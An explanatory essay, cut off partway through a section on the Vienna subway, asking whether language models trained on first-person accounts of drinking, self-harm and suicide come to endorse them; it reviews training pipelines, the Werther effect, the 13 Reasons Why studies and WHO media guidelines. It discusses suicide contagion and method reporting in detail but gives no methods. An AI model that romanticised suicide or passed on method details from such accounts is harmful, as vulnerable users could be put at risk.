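# Whether Language Models Turn Accounts of Harm in Their Training Data into Endorsements

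## What the question means and how a model learns from accounts of harm

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from its training data, a huge collection of writing that comes mostly from the web. People write online about their own drug use, self-harm, disordered eating and suicidal thoughts, so some of that writing ends up in the training data. An account of harm is a text that describes such things, often in the first person. Its author may want help, want to warn others, or just be recording what happened.

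A model trained on many such accounts can describe much of what people in those situations do and feel. That is often useful, since a chatbot with no information about craving would have little to offer someone trying to stop drinking. But some people describe the harmful act favorably, and the harder question is whether a model trained on their accounts will also describe it favorably when a user asks for advice.

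### From a forum post to a chatbot

Suppose someone posts on a public forum about drinking through a hard winter. The post can enter a model's training data after a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, an open archive of such pages. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts modern training collections at up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers reduce the pages to plain text, remove duplicates and apply rules of thumb meant to keep out unsafe material.

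Many developers don't release their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for each step of preparing it. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Their filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, and the team favoured pages with high scores, repeating the best up to seven times. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. None of these steps sorts pages by their attitude to what they describe, so a fluent post about drinking through the winter has a fair chance of getting through if its site isn't blocked.

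An account of harm would appear among plenty of other first-person writing. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl by format and found that personal blogs made up 22.9% of it, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%, and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. These shares depend heavily on the choice of filter. One common quality filter would raise the share of comment sections and discussion forums to 12.4%, while another would cut it to 4.4%.

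Most of this writing has nothing to do with harm. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Omni to label three million web pages, separating those that promote a harm from those that only discuss it. Their category of self-inflicted harm covers suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. In Common Crawl, 0.9% of pages promoted it and 0.4% discussed it. In FineWeb, a filtered collection, the figures were 1.6% and 1.3%. These numbers are rough. When human experts checked the labels on a small test set, about four in ten of the pages flagged as promoting self-inflicted harm were false alarms, and the set held only twelve true cases. Still, one page in a hundred would be about thirty million documents in a web collection the size of Olmo 3's.

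The share may not shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) points out that filtering removes data while larger models require more of it, and investigates whether very large training runs need filters.

Accounts of harm are more mixed than the word "promote" suggests. In *Decoding the Narratives*, Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) labelled 500 posts from four drug forums on Reddit. About two thirds of the posts mainly asked for advice, and a third mainly disclosed an experience. Dependency was the subject of 153 posts, safety of 81, withdrawal of 50 and recovery of only 14.

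Once the collection is ready, pretraining begins. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. For Olmo 3, building the base model took over 90% of the computing. Ettinger and colleagues then ran a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens, 5.9% of which were machine-written questions and answers derived from Reddit. Forum material can therefore enter training twice, and the second version may keep the facts but omit the person who reported them.

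A base model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled way of speaking for itself. It gains one in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant with rules and a character. Post-training usually includes fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure grades them. The resulting model has an assistant voice, which means the model speaking for itself to a user rather than quoting, role-playing or writing a character. Some researchers, however, regard the assistant as one of the many characters a model can write.

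The model therefore learns from the winter post before it is trained to be an assistant. Rerunning the whole training process with and without such posts would be the cleanest way to measure their effect. But Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their larger model cost about $2.75 million, and researchers on smaller budgets generally fine-tune an existing model instead. Results from fine-tuning need some care, because a small set of similar texts added late in training can have effects that the same texts would not have if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

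### What the training loss measures

During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares that guess with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a whole document, its loss, is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave that token given the tokens before it. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. For example, suppose each word in the invented sentence "Drinking made that winter bearable" is one token. If the model gives "bearable" a probability of 0.02 after the first four words, that word adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.2, the word adds only 1.6.

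The training loss has no term for who wrote a sentence, whether it is true, or whether the writer later regretted what it describes, so a joke and a clinical finding count in the same way. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) says that models "process all content as equivalent samples".

But the part of the formula after the bar can still carry information about the speaker, because it contains the preceding words, and those often reveal who is talking. "Drinking made that winter" is likely to continue differently in a letter from someone in recovery than in an advertisement for whisky. Training favours learning this difference because it improves the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues showed that a web address can provide the same kind of clue. When they put Wikipedia's address in front of the text to be generated, the output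 became less toxic, even from a model with ordinary pretraining. The drop was larger for a model that had seen each document's address during most of its training.

The formula also makes the position of a warning matter. The model predicts each word from the text before it, so a warning can affect its predictions of every sentence in an account only if it is printed above the account. A warning printed below is more text to predict, and may still shape what the model learns overall in a different way.

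Fine-tuning on example texts normally uses this same loss. Reinforcement learning and training on better and worse answers instead build somebody's judgement of the answer into the training objective, so a developer can penalise advice to drink however common it was in the earlier data.

### Content, framing and endorsement

The invented sentence has a content and a framing. The content is what the sentence describes: someone drank during a winter and found the winter easier to bear. The framing is the attitude it expresses, here something like gratitude. Adding "and it took me six years to stop" leaves the original content unchanged but changes the framing to regret.

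An endorsement is a statement in the assistant's own voice that recommends, normalises or praises the harmful act. By this definition, only the model's output can contain an endorsement, so the forum post does not contain one even if its author likes drinking. The model can present the same content in very different ways.

| Output | Invented example | Whose attitude it expresses | Endorsement? |
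|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed report | "One poster recalled that drinking had made a winter bearable." | The poster's | No |
| Short story the user asked for | "I was grateful for the drink that winter. It made the days bearable." | The narrator's | No |
| Warning | "Drinking can make a bad winter feel bearable for a while, but it can also leave you feeling worse." | The assistant's, against drinking | No |
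| Advice | "If this winter is getting you down, have a drink. It will make it bearable." | The assistant's, in favour | Yes |

The story keeps both the post's content and its framing, as the user asked. The warning is the easiest of the four to misjudge, because the assistant agrees in its own voice that the poster was right about the relief but still warns against drinking. A test that only searched for the claim would group the warning with the advice.

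Endorsement does not have to be advice, either. "Everyone drinks their way through January, it's nothing to worry about" recommends nothing, but it counts as endorsement because it normalises the drinking. An output that falls outside the definition can still do damage, because the definition covers whose view the output expresses and not how it affects readers. A story, for example, may upset or tempt the person who reads it.

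Philosophers of language have an older distinction that helps here, between using an expression and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates it with two sentences. "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. The entry adds that nobody has found an uncontroversial way to state the distinction exactly, and that a speaker can do both at once, as when a newspaper includes a few quoted words in its own sentence.

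Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply the distinction between use and mention to harmful language. Someone who repeats a hateful claim to rebut it mentions the claim without using it. Such mentions are hard to spot online because writers often leave out the quotation marks, and in 2024 GPT-4 still mistook at least a fifth of them for uses. The same mistake also affects filters for training data.

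In these terms, the attributed report mentions the poster's claim and the advice uses it. The story is harder to classify because its narrator uses the words in earnest, yet neither the assistant nor the user who ordered the story is committed to them. The warning uses part of the claim but rejects the conclusion a reader might draw from it. Gligorić and colleagues note that even using a statement need not commit the speaker to its truth. Endorsement is therefore narrower than use, because it requires the assistant itself to be speaking and to favour the act.

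### What a good test has to measure

A test of whether accounts turn into endorsements needs to measure separately how often the content returns in any form and how often the assistant approves of the act in its own voice. For example, two models might each answer a hundred questions about getting through a hard winter. Model A brings up drinking in 60 answers and recommends it in 2, while Model B brings it up in 20 and recommends it in all 20. A single score for talk about alcohol would rank Model A as worse, although Model B recommends drinking ten times as often.

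Even an endorsement rate means little without a comparison. Suppose a model recommends drinking in 5% of its answers after training on forum posts. If the same model without that training also recommends drinking in 5% of its answers to the same questions, the posts added nothing to the rate, and the approval has some other source, such as the original pretraining or a tendency to agree with users. A stricter comparison gives a second copy the same amount of training on unrelated text, because further training of almost any kind can disturb the habits a model learned in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues use a similar comparison to test how new data for Olmo 3 affects ability. They train one copy on five billion tokens of the new material mixed with five billion tokens of ordinary web text, and another on ten billion tokens of web text alone.

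Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of web pages and had them continue the text. When the opening already promoted some harm, the opening and continuation together were labeled toxic 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because a bland continuation of a toxic opening could still count as toxic. Base models also have no assistant voice with which to endorse anything, and pretraining teaches them to continue a page in the same spirit. Mendu and colleagues did not compare these models with one trained on cleaner data, and leave that experiment for future work.

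### Two simple answers

One answer is that a model copies whatever it reads. If so, training on affectionate accounts of drinking yields an assistant that is affectionate about drinking, and the endorsement rate rises with the content rate. Labeling the account, or identifying its author as someone in trouble, should make little difference. The other answer is that the model uses context to interpret the text. If so, it learns what struggling posters say from an account plainly written by one, and the assistant's own advice does not change. Researchers can distinguish between these answers by holding the content of the accounts fixed, changing the framing or the source, and measuring whether the endorsement rate changes.

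Some early experiments suggest that models use context when they learn, at least for plain facts. In *Taken out of context* (2023), the training data described invented chatbots through two named news sources that contradicted each other, and further examples confirmed one source more often. The fine-tuned model then followed the more reliable source about chatbots for which it had seen no such examples. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a related effect. The model was first trained on useful definitions with one marker and useless definitions with another, and it then learned new definitions more fully when they carried the marker that had accompanied useful ones. However, both experiments used artificial, clearly labelled material, and a forum post about a bad winter rarely comes with a record of its author's reliability. Both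 also concern which statements a model treats as true, and someone can believe that drinking brought a stranger relief without recommending it.

A model that can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones may also fail to act on the difference. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) put one untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction, into a model's prompt with irrelevant filler. They told the model to disregard unreliable sources, then asked a question that only the untrustworthy document answered. Every model they tried gave the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although the same models could correctly identify which kinds of source deserve more trust. Models that reasoned step by step before answering did better. The test covers documents in the prompt, which a model can consult word for word, whereas training data leaves a far more diffuse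 trace.

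## News reports and television drama about suicide

Human readers are the obvious comparison for a language model that learns from accounts of harm. For half a century, researchers have asked whether people become more likely to die by suicide after reading or watching an account of one. They have mostly compared death counts from before and after a widely seen story. Most of these stories were news reports that recommended nothing, but one was a television drama whose makers wanted to deter viewers from suicide.

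### How the Werther effect got its name

In 1774 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself after the woman he loves rejects him. Rumours spread that readers were imitating him, and authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book, although nobody had confirmed the imitation. According to *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021), the sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted in 1897 that some people are open to suggestion. But he thought imitation too rare to change a country's suicide rate, so he saw no use in stopping newspapers from printing stories about suicide.

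In *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (1974), the American sociologist David Phillips tested this using suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he looked up the number of suicides in the United States in the same month. He estimated how many there would have been without the story by averaging the same calendar month in the years before and after, which removes the effect of the season and of any steady rise or fall. For example, a Ku Klux Klan leader died by suicide on 1 November 1965, when newspapers revealed his Jewish ancestry. There were 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so Phillips expected 1,652 in November 1965. The actual number was 1,710, or 58 more.

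Suicides exceeded the expected number after 26 of 33 stories. If the stories had no effect, a result that lopsided would occur about seven times in ten thousand. The excess averaged 58 deaths per story over the month of publication and the month after. Phillips named this rise the Werther effect.

He then looked for signs that the stories were responsible. There was no excess in the month before a story. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the excess fell in that month, while for later stories more than half fell in the next. The national rise was larger the more days a death stayed on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, then the country's most popular newspaper. The rise also depended on where a story was publicized. British suicides fell by 2.7% on average after stories that the *London Daily Mirror* had not put on its front page, and rose by 13.5% after the two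 that it had.

Phillips also considered whether people were killing themselves out of grief for a public figure. If so, suicides should have risen sharply after US presidents died. They rose after five of eight presidents' deaths and fell after three, which is about what chance would produce.

### Thirty-one studies of news coverage

Many researchers have since repeated the exercise with daily or weekly counts and better statistics. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled 31 studies of news coverage of real suicides. Each study compared the number of suicides before the coverage with the number in a period of up to two months after it. The main results use only the 20 studies the team judged to have a moderate risk of bias, leaving out 11 with a serious risk.

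After news of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies). The studies typically tracked deaths for four weeks. When the news also reported how the celebrity died, deaths by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies).

Later authors sometimes leave out the important word "celebrity" when they cite the 13%. For suicide coverage in general, one extra article had no detectable effect. The pooled estimate was a rise of 0.2%, with an interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise.

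That near-zero figure is less reassuring than it looks, though. It describes the effect of a single additional article, and it comes from five studies that typically counted deaths only on the following day. If the effect compounded over ten extra articles, the upper end of the interval would mean a rise of about 8%. The studies also used broad search terms, so they lumped reports of deaths together with discussion of prevention. Stories about people who came through a crisis may lower the risk (the Papageno effect), so the harmful and helpful articles could cancel out in the average.

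The celebrity figure combines studies whose results differed far more than chance would explain. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other public figures. Small or null results also seemed to be missing from the published literature, which would make the pooled estimate too high. Three of the 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and dropping two of them reduced the rise to 10%. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues add that none of the studies took account of how well the coverage followed reporting guidelines. Sensational and careful coverage therefore counted alike, so the review provides little evidence about framing.

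### What death counts can and cannot show

Most of these studies use interrupted time series analysis. The researcher fits a model to the number of suicides before a story appeared, including the trend and seasonal pattern, uses it to forecast the number afterward, and checks whether the actual number was higher.

Suicide is too rare to study by following individual readers, though that would be more direct. *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives South Korea's rate as 25.7 deaths per 100,000 people in 2020, more than twice the average for developed countries. Even there, a researcher who followed 100,000 readers for a month would expect about two deaths. National records cover everyone and don't depend on what people remember or admit to.

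The main weakness of these studies is that death records don't show whether the person had seen the coverage. Researchers call such designs ecological because they link an event to a whole population without knowing which individuals it reached. A rise in suicides after a celebrity's death could include people who never saw the coverage, and another event in the same weeks could have caused the rise. Comparing several countries helps, as does checking whether deaths also changed for a cause that the story should not affect. Death counts also show only the net effect, so the total may hardly change if a story endangers some people and helps others.

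Researchers disagree about whether this evidence establishes causation. Domaradzki reviewed 108 papers, including 98 original studies, of which 69 found harm, 16 found no effect, 4 found protection and 9 had mixed results. He concludes that most research points to a real, causal relationship. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled effect sizes instead of counting findings, and they list their inability to test causality as a limitation. Their reading is safer, since counting findings gives weak and strong studies equal weight and can't correct for unpublished null results.

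### Robin Williams and three Korean singers

Robin Williams died on 11 August 2014, and media around the world covered his death heavily, often breaching guidelines for reporting suicide. Suicides over the next five months were about 10% higher than expected in the United States, Canada and Australia. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, applied the same kind of analysis to England and Wales and did not find a clear rise. They expected 1,949 suicides from August to December 2014, and there were 2,051, which was within the range their model allowed. Only October's count was unusually high, and October had been high the year before as well.

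Pitman and colleagues offer several explanations, all of which they acknowledge are speculative. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where his film *Mrs Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per head, compared with $0.84 in North America. British coverage may have been more restrained, although British journalists criticised it harshly at the time, and suicides rose in Canada and Australia despite successful efforts to improve reporting there. Middle-aged men in Britain may have had better access to help. Coroners may have recorded some suicides as something else.

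There may also have been a real rise that the study was too imprecise to detect. The 2,051 deaths are 5% more than expected, so the best estimate is a rise about half as large as elsewhere. England and Wales have far fewer suicides than the United States, which makes the forecast less precise. For October, the model's range was 355 to 435 deaths, so a 10% rise in that month alone would have been at the limit of what it could detect. The result is compatible with no effect and with a modest one. Pitman and colleagues warn against concluding that British audiences are immune.

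South Korea offers a different test because its journalists mostly stopped reporting how people had died. After new guidelines in July 2018, 88.5% of newspaper articles left out the method, as did 99.6% of the coverage when the singers Sulli and Hara Gu died in October and November 2019. Kim and colleagues still found an average of 270 suicides a week in the ten weeks after Sulli's death, about 15% more than the average of 235 in the same weeks of other years. After Hara Gu's death, the increase was about 12%. The increase was largest among people aged 10 to 29, and after Sulli's death it was much clearer in women than in men. After the male singer Jonghyun died in December 2017, the total rose by less than 4%, which could be chance, although some weeks were high.

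Kim and colleagues' headline figures are larger, with increases of 21%, 30% and 28% for the three deaths, but each figure is for the worst week out of ten. The two singers died six weeks apart in 2019, so their ten-week periods overlap, and the 30% and 28% are for almost the same week in December. The two deaths are effectively one episode, and the study can't divide the rise between them.

### A drama meant as a deterrent

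On 31 March 2017 Netflix released all thirteen episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a 17-year-old girl who dies by suicide and leaves tapes explaining who was to blame. Its makers showed her death in graphic detail because they believed seeing how painful it was would deter others. Three episodes began with warnings, and a website listed sources of help. More than a month later Netflix strengthened the warnings and added one about the whole series.

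Critics thought the rest of the story worked against this intention. The girl's attempt to get help fails, but her death forces the people she blames to listen to her. The framing was therefore mixed, because the plot presented suicide as effective even though one scene presented it as horrible.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, analysed US deaths from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the suicide rate rose by 28.9% in April 2017 (interval 9% to 53%), to the highest monthly rate in the five years. From April to December, they estimated 195 more deaths than forecast. There was no significant change among adults. Homicides, which they used as a check because the series should not affect them, did not change either. However, the rise was significant only in boys, although the team had expected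 the largest effect in girls. The rate was also above the forecast in March, when the series was available for at most a day.

In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues studied the same event, but used data going back to 1999 and an age range of 10 to 19. They tracked attention to the series through about 1.4 million Twitter posts, along with posts on Instagram. Attention peaked in April and had almost vanished by the end of June, so they examined April through June. They found 94 more suicides than expected, a rise of 13.3% (interval 5.5% to 21.1%). The rise was 12.4% in boys and 21.7% in girls, and there was none in older age groups.

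Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, reanalysed Bridge and colleagues' data and reached a more sceptical conclusion. After removing the long-term trend, he still found a rise in suicides among boys in April, but it was no larger than the one in March. He found no effect over the three months after the release. Among girls, there was a rise in April that had not begun in March, as would be expected if the series caused contagion, but the rise was not statistically significant.

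| | Bridge and colleagues | Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | Romer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 10–17 | 10–19 | 10–17 |
| Data begin | 2013 | 1999 | 2013 |
| Boys | Up 35% in April | Up 12.4%, April to June | Up in April, but no more than in March |
| Girls | Up 15% in April, not significant | Up 21.7%, April to June | Up in April, not significant |
| Extra deaths, both sexes | 195, April to December | 94, April to June | No estimate |

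### Why the same deaths gave different answers

Most of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the series. Suicide among young Americans had been rising since 2008, and the rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017. If a forecast for 2017 underestimates the existing upward trend, the deaths above the forecast look like an effect of the series.

Bridge and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that both of their models included a trend and a seasonal pattern, while Romer's had no seasonal term. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020) that their forecasting method extends a straight line, so it forecasts too low when a rising trend is getting steeper. He also saw no seasonal cycle after removing the trend. But he fitted the trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release, so his method would underestimate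 any lasting effect of the series by counting part of it as trend.

They also disagree about why deaths rose in March, before the series was released. Bridge and colleagues point out that Netflix advertised the series with trailers throughout that month. Romer thinks it implausible that a trailer would be as harmful as the series itself, and notes that online searches about suicide did not increase until April. Monthly figures can't settle this because they can't show whether deaths fell back at the end of March and rose again after the release, so Romer suggests using weekly counts.

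The results for girls conflict less than they seem to. About 36 girls aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month before the release, and with numbers that small a real change can easily miss statistical significance. Bridge and colleagues' interval for girls runs from an 11% fall to a 50% rise, which includes the 21.7% rise that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also had more deaths to analyze because they included 18- and 19-year-olds and two more months.

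The estimate of 195 deaths is the least reliable number in the dispute. Bridge and colleagues found that 137 of them remained when they left out April, and deaths were above the forecast in December, when hardly anyone was still posting about the series. A rise that continues for half a year after attention has gone looks more like the general trend than an effect of the series. The evidence for some rise among young people in April is much better, since even Romer found it in boys, although its cause remains uncertain.

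In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) found twelve usable studies, six on deaths and six on attempts. The estimate for deaths was an 18% rise (interval 9% to 27%), but it uses only two studies, both about *13 Reasons Why*, one from Canada and the other their own earlier study from the United States. They reanalysed both with a separate term for the month before the release, which addresses part of the objection about March. The estimate for attempts was a 33% rise, but the interval ran from a 16% fall to more than a doubling.

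The 18% figure comes from one series, and the older evidence on fiction is mixed. Of the four weaker studies of deaths, only one found an increase, after a German series about a young man's suicide. Several of the others combined stories about deaths with stories about attempts that somebody prevented. Domaradzki describes an episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty* after which attempts by the method in the episode rose by 17% in the following week, and 20% of patients said that the programme had influenced their decision.

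Surveys suggest that *13 Reasons Why* affected viewers in opposite ways. In one study that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues summarised in 2019, about half of the suicidal young patients who had seen the series said it had increased their risk. In another, of people who had liked the series on Facebook, 59% of those who already had suicidal thoughts reported fewer of them afterwards and 16.5% reported more. Neither sample is representative, and fans' responses are especially unreliable evidence of how the series affects people who disliked it. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 studies of the series, reports that some viewers became more willing to seek help, while some vulnerable viewers had more severe suicidal thoughts. *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* reports that internet searches related to suicide, including searches for crisis hotlines, rose by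 19% in the three weeks after the release.

### Identification, normalisation and knowledge of a method

Researchers usually offer three explanations for the Werther effect. Readers may identify with the person who died. Repeated coverage may normalise suicide, making it seem an acceptable way of dealing with problems. Or a report may make someone already at risk think of a particular method. A disapproving report could do this as well as an admiring one, because the effect depends on the report's content. Normalisation is the closest of the three to endorsement by a model, because it concerns whether the act seems acceptable.

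Knowledge of a method can't be the whole explanation. If coverage only changed which method people chose, deaths by that method would rise and the total would stay the same, but the total rises after celebrity deaths. The two percentages in the review of news coverage are easy to misread because they have different bases. Suppose a country has 1,000 suicides in four weeks, 300 of them by the method a celebrity used. A 30% rise in that method adds 90 deaths, while a 13% rise in the total adds 130, so at least 40 of the extra deaths were by other methods. In a country where the celebrity's method was more common, that method could account for the whole increase.

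The Korean deaths also support this. Suicides rose even though nearly all the coverage had left out the method, but readers could have learned it elsewhere. After *13 Reasons Why*, the increase that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found was also concentrated in a method other than the one shown, but the method shown was too rare among young people for them to analyse. None of this makes it safe to describe a method. The 30% rise is the largest of the pooled news effects, and editors can easily leave out a specific detail.

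Some evidence also supports identification. Effects are larger for entertainers than for other celebrities, and studies have found no rise after the deaths of famous people the public regarded as villains. In the five months after Robin Williams's death, there were 1,841 more suicides than expected in the United States, with the greatest increase among men. In Korea, suicides rose more steeply among women than men after Sulli's death, and a separate breakdown by age showed the steepest rise among people aged 10 to 29. But a popular entertainer's death also gets more coverage, and Phillips found that more coverage alone went with a larger rise. Most of the people in his sample were not widely known before they died, and quite a few had been in trouble with the law, so admiration can't have been necessary.

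Identification can also be made to fit almost any result. Bridge and colleagues expected a series about a girl to affect girls most, found a significant rise only in boys, and then pointed out that a male character also makes an attempt. They may be right, but an explanation chosen after seeing the results needs a new test. People could also identify with the situation of someone of a different age or sex, which death records don't capture.

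Normalisation is the hardest of the three explanations to isolate, because all three predict that more coverage will lead to more deaths. To test it, researchers would need to know what readers thought of suicide before and after the coverage, and death counts don't measure that. Normalisation therefore has the weakest evidence, although it is the explanation most relevant to the question about language models.

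### From readers to models

Studies of the Werther effect measure what people do after reading or watching something. An account of harm in a language model's training data can injure someone through a chatbot only if training on it changes the model's responses to users, and those responses change what a user does. The studies bear mainly on the second step, and even there only by analogy, because their subjects read newspapers and watched television.

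The first step works differently in a model. Identification requires a reader who shares something with the person in the story, such as age or state of mind. Pretraining works the same way whether the story is about a teenage girl or an elderly actor. A person may also read an account during a crisis, when they are especially vulnerable, while a model trains on millions of documents and has no comparable period. A 13% rise in deaths after celebrity news therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model trained on that news would speak well of suicide.

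Either step can also happen without the other. A model might pick up an approving attitude that never reaches a vulnerable user, because later training suppresses it or nobody asks. A model might also endorse nothing and still pass on details from an account to someone at risk, which a low endorsement rate would not rule out. The 30% rise in deaths by a reported method is a reason to take this second case seriously, since the news stories behind it did not have to praise anything.

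Even the second step may be stronger or weaker with a chatbot than with a newspaper. A front page shows millions of people the same words on the same day, so a small effect on each of them can appear in national figures. A chatbot answers one person at a time, can respond to what that person has just written, and may continue for hours. There is also no date on which everyone sees the same answer, so researchers cannot make a before-and-after comparison. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues see a milder version of this problem with streaming, where viewers can start a series whenever they like.

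The first step is easier to study in models than in people, because an experimenter can choose a model's training data and compare the model with a copy trained on something else. Phillips could only compare a month with the same month in the years before and after.

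## Guidelines for writing about suicide

Because news organisations will continue to report suicides, health bodies publish safe-messaging guidelines on how journalists and others can write about suicide without adding to the risk. The guidelines list features of a text that may do harm or good, and researchers can look for the same features in a language model's output. How useful this is depends on whether the features affect readers.

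### What the World Health Organization asks for

*Preventing suicide* (2023) is the fourth edition of a guide for media professionals first published in 2000. The World Health Organization (WHO) produced it with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), whose *2026 Suicide The Media Outreach Brief* (2026) still refers journalists to it.

WHO lists eight things journalists should avoid. They should not make a suicide the top story or keep repeating it, describe the method, or identify the place. They should not sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution to problems. They also should not reduce a death to one cause, write sensational headlines, use pictures, recordings or social media links, or report the details of a suicide note.

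Journalists should also tell readers where to find help, give accurate facts, and report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts. They should take particular care when reporting celebrity deaths and when interviewing people who are bereaved or have been suicidal. They should recognise that this work may affect their own health.

Most of the prohibitions concern content, such as the method or the place, but the rule against romanticising and normalising suicide concerns framing. This rule comes closest to a ban on endorsement. According to WHO, a text normalises suicide if it makes suicide look like a common reaction to life's circumstances. Single words can also break the rule. WHO rejects "successful suicide" because it implies that death was desirable, and "committed suicide" because it implies a crime.

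### The evidence behind each rule

WHO calls the evidence that the media can help or hinder suicide prevention "overwhelming". That may be fair for coverage as a whole, but not for each individual rule. WHO also attributes the 13% rise after celebrity suicides to "sensationalist" reporting, but the pooled studies did not separate sensationalist reporting from other coverage.

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, tested the recommendations one by one. They turned 15 sets of guidelines into a checklist and applied it to 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers, all from the first half of 2005. For each article, they measured how much the suicide rate changed between an earlier week and the week after publication, in the regions where more than a tenth of people saw the newspaper. The earlier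 week ended eight days before publication, in case television had carried the story first.

Of the 23 features on the harmful list, five were associated with a rise in deaths. The other 18, including naming the person, naming the place, printing a photograph and quoting a suicide note, were not significantly associated with a rise or a fall. These features could still be harmful, because some were rare (only 24 articles quoted a note) and six months of deaths in a small country may be too few to show a modest effect.

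The positive results also need care. The team made about 45 such comparisons across all its lists. About two would look significant by chance, but 11 were significant, so some of the links are probably real, though it is hard to know which. Articles that appeared in the same region in the same week also share nearly the same death count, so the 497 articles provide much less information than 497 independent ones would.

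WHO cites other evidence for some of the rules. Gould and colleagues studied clusters of youth suicides in the United States. They found that the first death in a cluster was often accompanied by newspaper stories that ran on the front page or with a picture, had an explicit headline, and gave details such as the person's name or the existence of a note.

| WHO rule | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
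| Leave out the method | Deaths by the reported method rose 30% after celebrity suicides. In Austria, a method in the headline had no significant link. | Good data on deaths |
| Take extra care with celebrities | Suicides rose 13% after celebrity deaths. | Good data on the risk, none on what careful coverage changes |
| Avoid prominence and repetition | Phillips found larger rises after longer front-page coverage. In Austria, repetition went with more deaths, but a front-page position did not. | Fairly good data on quantity |
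| Don't identify the place | No significant link in Austria. The Vienna subway is the best-known case. | One local case |
| Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise | Austrian articles about a "suicide epidemic" went with more deaths, but not after adjustment for other features. | Mostly expert judgement |
| Don't give a single cause | No significant link in Austria. | Inference from the theory that readers identify with the person |
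| Avoid explicit headlines, pictures and notes | No significant link in Austria, but Gould and colleagues found all three around youth clusters. | Mixed data |
| Give facts and avoid myths | Myths went with more deaths even after adjustment, but only 11 articles contained one. | Direct but thin data |
| Tell readers where to find help | Austrian articles with contact details went with more deaths. | Expert judgement, with conflicting data |
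| Report how people coped | Randomised trials found fewer suicidal thoughts. | Experiments, though not on deaths |

The remaining two rules, on interviews and on journalists' own health, mainly protect people other than the reader.

### The Vienna subway

Suicides on the Vienna subway rose steeply from 1984, while sensational reports of them were common. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and opened talks with the media, which agreed to stop reporting individual cases. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck) includes attempts and puts the fall at more than 80%. The review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide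 at Railroads* gives the counts for that figure as 19 people in the first half of the year and 3 in the second.

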